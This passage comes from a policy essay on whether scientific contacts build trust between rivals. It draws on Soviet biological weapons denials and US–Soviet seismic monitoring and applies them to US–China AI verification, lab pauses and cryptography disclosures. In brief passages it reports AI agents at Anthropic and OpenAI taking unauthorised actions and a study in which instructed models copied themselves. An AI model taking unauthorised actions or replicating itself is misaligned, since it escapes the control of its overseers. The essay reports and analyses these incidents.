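Later that October, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Internal papers in Hoffman (2010), *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show how Moscow reacted. In December officials decided to stick to the meat story. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that an investigation was under way, but the defence minister objected and the diplomats backed down the next day. That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured the American secretary of state, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons."

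Leitenberg counts up to fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior Americans and Britons pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the Soviet biological weapons programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Hoffman is less sure how much he knew before May 1990, when a Politburo colleague sent him a misleading memo about it. Gorbachev had already cut his army by 500,000 men. In the trust game, a state is either security-seeking or aggressive, but the Soviet Union under Gorbachev restrained itself in some fields while it cheated on biological weapons. Americans could therefore judge his intentions on conventional forces correctly and still be wrong about biological weapons.

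Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told President George Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Yeltsin later said the KGB had privately admitted the military's responsibility while Moscow was denying it.

Scientific contacts then helped to establish what had happened. Alexei Yablokov, a biologist on the Soviet side of the 1988 talks, had become a government adviser on ecology and health. A note from his office by Ryabkov and Revin (1991) concluded that the official account was untrue and that the Defence Ministry had caused the outbreak. In 1992 a letter from the office, by Ryabkov (1992), asked for help for an expedition that Meselson was leading to the city, citing Meselson's long work in the joint group on biological weapons. The expedition included Alexis Shelokov, who had been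 in the American delegation, and Olga Yampolskaya, one of the doctors who had described the tainted meat to Meselson in 1986.

The team saw autopsy slides of tissue from between the victims' lungs, which showed damage characteristic of inhaled anthrax. Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that the victims had inhaled spores rather than caught the disease from meat. After a second visit that August, the team could place nearly all the victims it had identified in a narrow strip running south-east from Compound 19, past the ceramics factory. The cluster of cases at the factory, which the doctors had cited in support of the meat story, turned out to be strong evidence against it.

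The investigation succeeded, but only thirteen years after the deaths and after the government had changed. It explained the accident without revealing the programme. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, which could have come from permitted defensive research, while American weapons experts insisted that the release must have been pounds. The West learned the programme's full size from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Foreign inspectors never got into Russia's three main military laboratories, which were still closed when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Russia has since returned to officially denying that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

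### A radar too big to hide

The Soviet Union also broke the ABM Treaty, which allowed large early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space.

Velikhov, the physicist who led the Soviet campaign against missile defences, may not have known that the official account of the radar was false. When an interviewer asked him about it in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Evgeny Velikhov, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he gave the purpose that his government had "officially stated". He may have answered this way because he had no other information, or because he had doubts and could not voice them. Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the Central Committee staff, did know. He conceded that the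 radar violated the treaty in a memo that December, which the National Security Archive has published.

The government used its scientists' good reputation. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* reports that it transferred the station to the Academy of Sciences in 1988. It had also let American scientists and members of Congress visit. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that Shevardnadze used their visit in negotiations to demand access to American sites. None of this persuaded the US government, which had photographs of the radar and knew where it was.

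In September 1989 Shevardnadze told Baker that the radar was for early warning and that its builders had chosen the site for convenience and cost, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). A month later he admitted to the Soviet parliament that it was "an open violation" of the treaty, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. An American official told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the straighter the Soviets could be about such issues, "the greater the degree of confidence". Pasechnik defected in October too, and within a year Shevardnadze had given Baker the false denial about biological weapons. Soviet leaders risked little by admitting to a radar that everyone could already see, so the admission was poor evidence that they would be honest about laboratories hidden from outsiders.

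### What an assurance is worth

Suppose again that a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is security-seeking, and that a security-seeking rival's scientists would give friendly assurances 90% of the time. The table shows how much the government should change its estimate if the rival's scientists give assurances, and if they decline to.

| Chance of an assurance if the rival is aggressive | Belief after an assurance | Belief if the scientists decline to give one |
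|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.09 |

The weight of an assurance depends on how differently the scientists would speak under the two governments. If the difference is large, an assurance can raise belief well above the 1/2 that restraint requires, but a refusal to give one is alarming.

Scientists' honesty doesn't solve the problem, because they may not know what their government is doing. In a simple example, no scientist ever lies, but an aggressive government tells only one in ten about its secret programme. Those who know decline to give assurances, and the rest give them 90% of the time. A foreigner who asks one of these scientists at random will hear an assurance 81% of the time, and hearing one raises the foreigner's belief that there is no secret programme only from 0.4 to 0.43. Some of the Soviet biologists of 1986 were probably honest but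 uninformed in this way. Getting to know them better would have shown that they were honest, but not whether a secret programme existed.

Asking more scientists helps if they learned what they know separately. If five scientists give assurances, and each would independently give them 60% of the time under an aggressive government, belief that the government is restrained rises to 0.84. If all five are repeating one official briefing, belief is 0.5, the same as with one scientist.

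The choice of question matters too. Nearly any Soviet biologist would have said that his country kept its treaties, so that answer provided almost no evidence that it did. It was harder to invent a consistent account of where 96 patients had lived and worked. Meselson believed the story when he heard it, but his questions about dates, households and workplaces produced the facts that later helped to disprove it.

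### Is China's concern about AI safety performative?

AI researchers today can check more of each other's work than the biologists could. Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their leading models, so foreigners can test them directly. But even a researcher who fully understands a company's public models may know nothing about military ones. American lab staff sign confidentiality agreements, and officials with security clearances can't discuss classified work. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. If such rules apply equally whatever a government intends, people's silence isn't evidence of those intentions, though a suspicious listener may still take it for guilt. Participants in unofficial US–China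 dialogues say that the technical experts they need are often absent, according to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026).

That article quotes a blunter objection from Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official. He suggests that China's stated concerns about AI safety are performative and serve "to make the Americans look bad". If he is right, the worries Chinese scientists express abroad reveal little about what Beijing will do.

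Some of China's conduct supports him. The United States sent technical experts and senior security officials to the official talks in Geneva in 2024. China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on chip exports, according to people familiar with the meeting. Chinese labs have also been comparatively lax, and the documents DeepSeek released with its v4 model in April 2026 omitted safeguards common at American labs.

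Both have other explanations. The labs may think their models too weak to be very dangerous, or lack the money and time for testing. As for Geneva, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior power, so a sincerely worried government might also have refused. Suppose a sincerely worried government would have behaved as China did half the time, and one only pretending to worry would have done so three-quarters of the time. Someone who had put the probability that China was sincere at 0.5 should then have lowered it to 0.4.

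Scientists' public speeches are weak evidence that their government is sincere. In April 2026 Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, spoke at an event in the US Capitol and called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. They may well have meant it, but a government that was only pretending to share their concern would also have been glad to send them. China's domestic policy is more informative, because few Americans are watching it. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they launch many public AI services. But the assessments deal largely with forbidden political content, so they are better evidence that Beijing wants to control AI output than that it fears losing control of AI.

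Chinese researchers have given stronger evidence of their own concern by publishing results that embarrass Chinese companies. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University reported that a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba copied itself in 90% of trials, and one from the American firm Meta in 50%. The researchers had told both models to copy themselves and given them the tools to do it, so the result doesn't show that either would try to escape unprompted. But researchers who wanted to make Americans look bad would be unlikely to publish a test in which the Chinese model did worse.

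Fedasiuk's charge is therefore unconvincing against at least some Chinese scientists, but much harder to dismiss against their government. Sheehan's point that understanding is hard to fake doesn't answer the charge against the government. In 1989 the Soviet delegates discussed dangerous pathogens and inspection committees with evident expertise, while their government ran the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

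Many in China have the same suspicion about Americans. The article that quotes Fedasiuk also reports Chinese fears that American labs use safety to control how the technology develops, and that requests to share safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese secrets. An American researcher who denies this may be sincere, but a Chinese official has to ask whether the researcher would know if the fears were justified. The double agent who misled Moscow after 1969 was working for the FBI and the Army, and even the National Security Council had not been told about the operation.

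## Turning scientific contact into costly or checkable steps

The Soviet biologists asked Americans to take their word about laboratories that no foreigner could inspect. In the same years, Soviet and American seismologists were working out how each country could check the other's nuclear tests for itself. Realists want a government to lose something by making a promise or by breaking it, and scientists can't take on that loss for their government. But they can sometimes propose a step that requires the government to give something up, or build the instrument that lets a rival check the government's promise.

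### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

The treaty that Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground. Washington had wanted up to five inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, and Moscow refused, according to *An appreciation*, an obituary of Evgeny Velikhov (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025). Distant seismometers could detect large underground explosions but could not reliably distinguish small ones from earthquakes. Opponents of a complete ban could therefore argue that it would be unenforceable.

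Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited Ronald Reagan to do the same, but Reagan declined. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, and it lasted until February 1987. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during it.

In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen on Niels Bohr's idea of an "open world", Velikhov told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that Moscow would let foreigners set up seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already promoting a plan to put stations around both countries' sites. In May 1986, just after returning from the burning reactor at Chernobyl, Velikhov signed an agreement with the NRDC on behalf of the Soviet Academy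 of Sciences.

Velikhov urged the Americans to arrive within about a month, long before any Soviet team could expect permission to work in the United States. The plan met strong opposition in the Politburo because the Soviet Union would be opening a secret area and getting nothing back. But the NRDC had moved fast, and by July its seismologists were taking measurements less than 200 kilometres from the test site. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that they had placed about a dozen devices in the hills. By then, sending them home would have embarrassed a leader who was campaigning for openness. The episode fits Evangelista's theory that one well-placed adviser can achieve a lot in a centralised state, though the main account comes from Velikhov's friends, two of whom helped organise the project.

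### What the stations measured

Soviet nuclear testing had stopped, so the first seismologists had no nuclear explosions to record. They instead measured how well the local rock carried vibrations and how small an event their instruments could detect. In September 1987 fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions in the region to test the three stations that by then surrounded the site. They also wanted to know how efficiently high-frequency waves travelled, because these waves can help reveal small explosions.

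The rock mattered because of an older dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded that limit. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from the magnitude of the tremors. But the hard, old rock of Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock under the American test site in Nevada, so a bomb of the same size produces a stronger signal at foreign stations when it is tested in Kazakhstan.

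A small error in magnitude produces a large error in estimated yield. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in a bomb's yield, and analysts fail to subtract the 0.3 added by the Kazakh rock, they will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. They would then mistake a legal explosion of 120 kilotons for an illegal one of 300.

Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, write that uncertainty about monitoring had been a reason for distrust and a pretext for delaying negotiations. In their view, the project got the talks moving by showing both governments that mutual monitoring worked and that the allegations of Soviet breaches were mistaken. They work at the Moscow institute that supplied the Soviet team, so they have some reason to think well of the project, but any seismologist could check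 the point about the rock.

The two governments took up verification themselves in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Each exploded a nuclear device at its own site, in Nevada that August and at Semipalatinsk in September, while specialists from the other side measured the yield. The Americans favoured a method in which the shock wave crushes a cable buried close to the bomb, and the speed of the crushing shows the size of the explosion. The experiment brought foreign specialists much closer to a live test than the NRDC had ever been. In 1990 the governments signed new verification rules for the 1974 treaty, which then came into force.

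### What Moscow paid and what it got

The moratorium delayed Soviet work on new warheads while American work continued, and the stations made a major military site somewhat less secret. Moscow alone made these sacrifices, but Gorbachev could resume testing whenever he liked, and eventually did. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studied how leaders judge their adversaries, concludes that Gorbachev's proposals of 1985 and 1986 were not costly enough to count as strong signals.

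They did not change Reagan's mind. In December 1985, four months into the halt, Reagan was still saying that Gorbachev was dedicated to traditional Soviet goals.

Congress was more receptive. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the House the first seismogram from Kazakhstan, and the House voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviet Union kept to its own halt. The administration later defeated the measure. The scientists had weakened the objection about verification, but opponents also argued that the country needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones, and better seismometers had no bearing on that argument.

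The United States stopped testing only in 1992, when Congress ordered tests to end by October 1996 if other countries had stopped too. The law allowed up to fifteen final tests, but the Clinton administration conducted none. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in September 1996. By early 2025, 178 countries had ratified it, but it had not taken effect because the United States and eight others had not ratified it. Von Hippel and colleagues credit the Kazakhstan stations with reviving support for a ban in Congress. That is plausible for 1986, but by 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, which gave Congress a much simpler reason to think the United States could do without new warheads.

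The seismologists therefore did more for verification than for trust. They helped Moscow take a step that meant giving something up, and they gave both governments better evidence about a method that could support a treaty. They did not get the United States to match Soviet restraint while Moscow was offering it.

The NRDC and Velikhov also arranged other visits. In 1989 Americans measured the radiation from a real warhead on a Soviet cruiser off Yalta, over the objections of Yuli Khariton, the scientific leader of the Soviet bomb programme. They also visited a laser that the Pentagon had said could attack satellites, and found that it could not. American intelligence was wrong about the laser, though it had been right about the anthrax at Sverdlovsk. Physical evidence settled both questions, but the Soviet government let foreigners collect it at the time only at the laser site.

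### How leaders read costly signals

The theory of costly signals assumes that leaders notice when a rival's actions involve sacrifice or risk, and ignore statements that involve neither. Yarhi-Milo tested this in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviews with former officials. The article compares how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary in three cases: Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the United States' view of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and during Ronald Reagan's second term.

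Some actions that required Soviet leaders to give something up did change American minds. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, began to reconsider in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted American terms for removing medium-range missiles. The start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan in April 1988 and Gorbachev's proposals for competitive elections that summer convinced them that Soviet aims had changed.

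But Reagan also gave great weight to things that required little sacrifice from Moscow. He cited his impressions of Gorbachev from their four summits. He had privately handed over lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and when some of them began to get exit permits, he took it as evidence of good faith.

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. In 1990 he wrote that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had "given up its long-term aggressive designs". The intelligence agencies looked mainly at Soviet weapons and treated Gorbachev's diplomacy as a way to gain time. They didn't revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after the president had.

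Leaders can also believe assurances backed only by words when they should ignore them. Neville Chamberlain met Adolf Hitler in September 1938 and came away with the impression that "here was a man who could be relied upon". His ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, kept sending reassuring reports almost until German troops entered Prague the following March. Henderson had the kind of close, friendly contact that supporters of scientific exchange hope for, and it made British policy worse.

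Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which leaders judged correctly, and none of the cases is about scientists. The evidence on Weinberger comes from memoirs and interviews because most of his papers are still classified. But the study gives reason to doubt that a well-designed signal is enough by itself, since Reagan and Weinberger sat in the same cabinet, had access to the same intelligence and disagreed about what it showed.

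Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, examined the same problem in two survey experiments with members of the American public, about the 2015 agreement under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Costly signals of reassurance polarised opinion, because they had the most effect on the people who needed reassurance least, while those who were already suspicious tended to dismiss them.

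An example with invented figures shows why this matters for restraint. Suppose a concession is three times as likely to come from a security-seeking state as from an aggressive one. A hawk who accepted this ratio would raise their trust from 0.3 to 0.56, above the 1/2 that the trust game requires. If the same hawk thought the concession only 1.2 times as likely to come from a security-seeking state, perhaps because the rival needed to save money anyway, their trust would rise only to 0.34. A dove who starts at 0.6 is above 1/2 even without the concession.

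The participants were ordinary citizens, and officials may weigh evidence differently. Discussion among advisers may not correct the bias. In a later experiment by Kertzer and other colleagues, new information changed groups' assessments of an adversary less than it changed individuals' assessments. That experiment was about whether an adversary would stand firm, so it is only indirect evidence about reassurance.

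Scientific contact may be more useful for learning which steps would persuade a rival than as a signal in its own right. Gorbachev knew which exit permits Reagan would notice because Reagan had given him the names. Similarly, experts who talk regularly can learn what evidence the sceptics on the other side would accept, so that their governments can avoid gestures that nobody there would recognise.

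### Steps open to AI developers

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was an early attempt to apply the theory to AI. It gave examples of all four kinds of cost, including public commitments to test models, investment in testing facilities, tools that account for chip use in data centres, and research that makes models easier to interpret. It also treated companies as senders of signals in their own right, citing Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude chatbot until after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

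The brief warned that companies may have different interests from their home governments, and that foreign officials may misread the companies' actions. It recommended that governments discuss costly signals in dialogues with their competitors. But several of its examples would do little to distinguish a security-seeking state from an aggressive one. A country trying to win the race would also want good testing facilities and models it understood, because accidents would slow it down.

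Four steps often raised in American–Chinese discussions differ in who bears the burden, who can check them and how quickly the side taking them can reverse them.

| Step | Who pays | Who can check | How fast the sender can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results | The developer or evaluator, which reveals a model's weaknesses and its own methods | Anyone who can run the same tests on the same model | It can't recall the results, but can stop sharing with the next model |
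| Opening computing centres to inspection | The government and the operator, which lose secrecy | The inspectors, at the sites they are allowed to enter | In a day, by sending the inspectors home |
| Publishing incidents | The developer, which risks its reputation and perhaps lawsuits | Outside reviewers with access to the records | It can't withdraw the report, but can hide the next incident |
| Delaying a training run | The developer, which loses time | Mostly its own staff | At once, and possibly in secret |

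A government learns most from a step that requires its rival's government to give something up. In three of the four rows, a private company can make the whole sacrifice while its government gives up nothing. A step is also more reassuring if the government observing it would have warning before its rival could exploit a reversal. For example, a government can expel inspectors quickly, but everyone would notice.

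Companies have already begun to publish reports of incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had described cases in which their AI agents took unauthorised actions, and had arranged for METR, an independent group that tests AI models, to review them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that their teams had to meet set criteria before they could return. A company gains little by inventing such failures, so the reports are fairly believable. But a rival can also learn from them what the models can do. The incidents at Anthropic happened during tests of models running without their normal cyber safeguards, and a reader in Beijing might learn more about American hacking tools than about American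 caution.

### Anthropic's delay as a message to Beijing

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files needed to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from the teams that make its models more capable.

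Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about 12–23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead, which sounds like a real sacrifice.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reached a much lower figure in their response to the essay, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Their median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, less than 2% of the lead. The main reason is probably that research continues when one training run stops. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one that would have started in November, and other companies carry on regardless. The estimate comes from a model of a process that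 nobody has observed, and nobody can really be as precise as two to three days. But the true figure could be several times higher and still be far below six weeks.

The estimate also shows that Anthropic may fall behind OpenAI or Google, but if another American company takes its place at the front, the United States stays about as far ahead of China as before. The delay is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up some commercial advantage for safety, but very weak evidence of what the American government would give up. No government chose the delay, so it doesn't count as restraint between states.

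Chinese officials can also read the rest of the essay, in which Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Better security for model weights is sensible whatever a company's motives, but it makes the models harder for China to copy. A suspicious official could conclude that Anthropic had paused to secure its models before speeding up development. If Chinese intelligence agencies behave like those in Yarhi-Milo's cases, they will in any case pay more attention to how many chips American companies are installing.

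People outside Anthropic also can't easily confirm that the run hasn't started. The Soviet moratorium was weak evidence of Gorbachev's intentions too, but he let Americans monitor the test site. Anthropic could similarly give an outside reviewer access to its computing records for the six weeks. This wouldn't increase what Anthropic gives up by delaying, but it would show that a developer can prove it has paused, which nobody has yet done for a rival government.

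In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, and said that the leading labs would need a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The American mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't believe this was a genuine call to slow down. Chinese officials are unlikely to be easier to persuade.

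Anthropic has also pledged that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer almost too small to comment on. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give it more credit. Using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development, they calculate that a 14-day wait before every new model would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers go on using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Still, a repeated wait delays progress more than a single one, and it gives outsiders a fixed rule to check the company's conduct against, if they can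 see the records.

Lifland wants a much bigger step. He argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insists on racing, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it safely can. A national pause would answer the objection that only one company bears the burden. But it would also expose the United States to the risk that realists stress, and the US response to the Soviet moratorium is a discouraging precedent.

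### What rivals could work on together

Joint research on checking could reduce that risk, if it does not reveal too much. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four areas of work and considered four dangers of working with a rival. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

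| Area | Example | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a partner builds in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States bend the standards to suit their own firms |
| Shared infrastructure | Software or computing for safety research | A partner uses it to build stronger models, or tampers with it |
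| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help to make weapons | The tests reveal knowledge about the weapons |

The paper judges verification and protocols less risky than infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification usually confirms a claim one side has made, so it need not reveal anything new about a model. The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors of a set resolution. To guard against a partner who designs a way to cheat, the paper suggests developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

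This ranking is slightly at odds with the official agenda, since pre-release testing is one of the few scientific subjects the American side has proposed for the talks. Governments could still exchange methods for less sensitive tests. The work on incidents fits the talks better, because the new US–China incident channel lacks an agreed definition of an incident and rules on what to report and to whom.

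The authors say they assessed risks rather than benefits, so a low-risk area may not be valuable. None of them listed a Chinese affiliation, and Chinese officials might see more danger in verification than the authors do, particularly if it depended on features built into American chips.

### Where AI verification stands

In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues called methods for verifying the use of computing power "nascent". They also found that methods for formally proving that a system meets a specification were badly underdeveloped for language models and AI agents. Fifteen months later, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

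Some of the ideas are fairly clear in theory. For example, a developer could save snapshots of a model at intervals during training. An inspector would then pick some intervals at random, repeat the computation and check that it leads from one snapshot to the next. If the developer had faked 5% of the intervals, an inspector who repeated 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one fake. The inspector would need access to the data and the model, or a secure facility that did the checking without revealing either. The developer would also have to be unable to tamper with the records.

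Verifying a pause is harder, because the inspector has to show that something didn't happen. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so a busy data centre isn't evidence of a breach. Unlike the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, a limit on computing power also becomes less meaningful over time, as better methods get more capability out of the same chips.

American and Chinese researchers could start with a test closer to the chemical explosions of 1987. Each side might try to deceive the other about a small, harmless training run whose details both know, to see whether the checks catch the deception. Neither government would need to open a sensitive site, and each would learn how far to trust the checks before a treaty depended on them.

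Even a method that passed would cover only the computers that a government had declared. Seismologists had an advantage because they could detect nuclear tests from abroad. The Americans did not need a station at the Soviet Union's other test site, on Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, because instruments in Norway already covered it well. Secret training runs produce no comparable signal, so a government looking for them has to rely on chip sales, electricity use, satellite pictures and people willing to talk.

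## Frontier lab researchers as carriers of trust

An AI company's staff can say the most about its training runs. They choose the data, watch new abilities appear and test the model months before outsiders see it. A researcher who learns of a better safeguard can also help put it into the next model, whereas a Soviet physicist who wanted fewer missiles had to persuade a leader to build fewer.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a model once its weights are public. If a researcher at Alibaba learned a good filtering method from a researcher at Anthropic, Alibaba could use it without a treaty. If Alibaba then published the weights, the Anthropic researcher could download the model and test whether the dangerous knowledge was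 missing, rather than take Alibaba's word for it.

Political leaders also need what lab staff know. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, among others, to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls the invitation unprecedented. It also describes an executive order, signed by Donald Trump that month, under which developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. A lab may already have studied the model for much longer, so officials depend on its staff for early warning.

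### The cryptography warnings

The government got such a warning in 2026, about the cryptography that protects bank payments and private messages. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had developed with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on earlier attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected systems in use, and Anthropic published both.

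Later findings were more sensitive. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told two government bodies about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. These were the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI evaluator. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Their conversations with the administration had begun in the summer and stayed secret for months.

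On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate speed-up of the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It cited private disclosures from AI companies, and eight technology companies backed the call, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. Both companies moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

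This is close to the best access to government that researchers could hope for. Lab staff found a danger, reached officials with authority and helped to change national policy within months, whereas Velikhov's advice on Star Wars took years to prevail. But the US government had already planned the move to new cryptography, so the labs mainly changed its timetable. They were also asking the government to protect itself, which it could do whatever China did.

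The government's influence on the labs is harder to judge. VandeHei reported that the administration asked the labs to pause this line of work and that it was unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team coordinating with the agency. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

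Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and noted that American labs were not the only ones doing such research. The argument is reasonable for cryptography, where finding a weakness early gives defenders time to replace the system. But the same argument also keeps both states racing in the trust game, because each expects the other to go ahead.

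The US government has more control over what labs release. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. VandeHei wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, mostly out of public view. Officials can keep a model off the market, but it is much less clear that they can stop a company from developing one, or that they want to.

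The episode probably did not increase trust between the United States and China. Chinese banks can follow the NSA's public advice as easily as American ones, but intelligence officials feared that China would steal the underlying work, and the labs restricted access to it. Chinese officials now know that American companies hold undisclosed methods of attacking cryptography and have discussed them with the NSA, America's code-breaking agency. The access that lets lab researchers influence the American government also gives China a reason to treat them as part of it.

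### Who has met whom

American and Chinese lab staff meet, though not often. The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started with two colleagues in October 2023. Participants met first near Oxford, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists many professors but few employees of leading developers.

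Lab staff were better represented at the May 2026 Singapore meeting that led to Casper and Mindermann's document. Outside these meetings, people in both countries signed an October 2025 open statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public supported it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted signatories among the staff of eight companies.

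| Statement | Staff of American developers | Staff of Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing dialogue, March 2024 | None listed | Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research |
| Venice dialogue, September 2024 | One Anthropic researcher | Zhipu's chief scientist |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 15 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of them company leaders | The chief executive of Z.ai, as Zhipu now calls itself |
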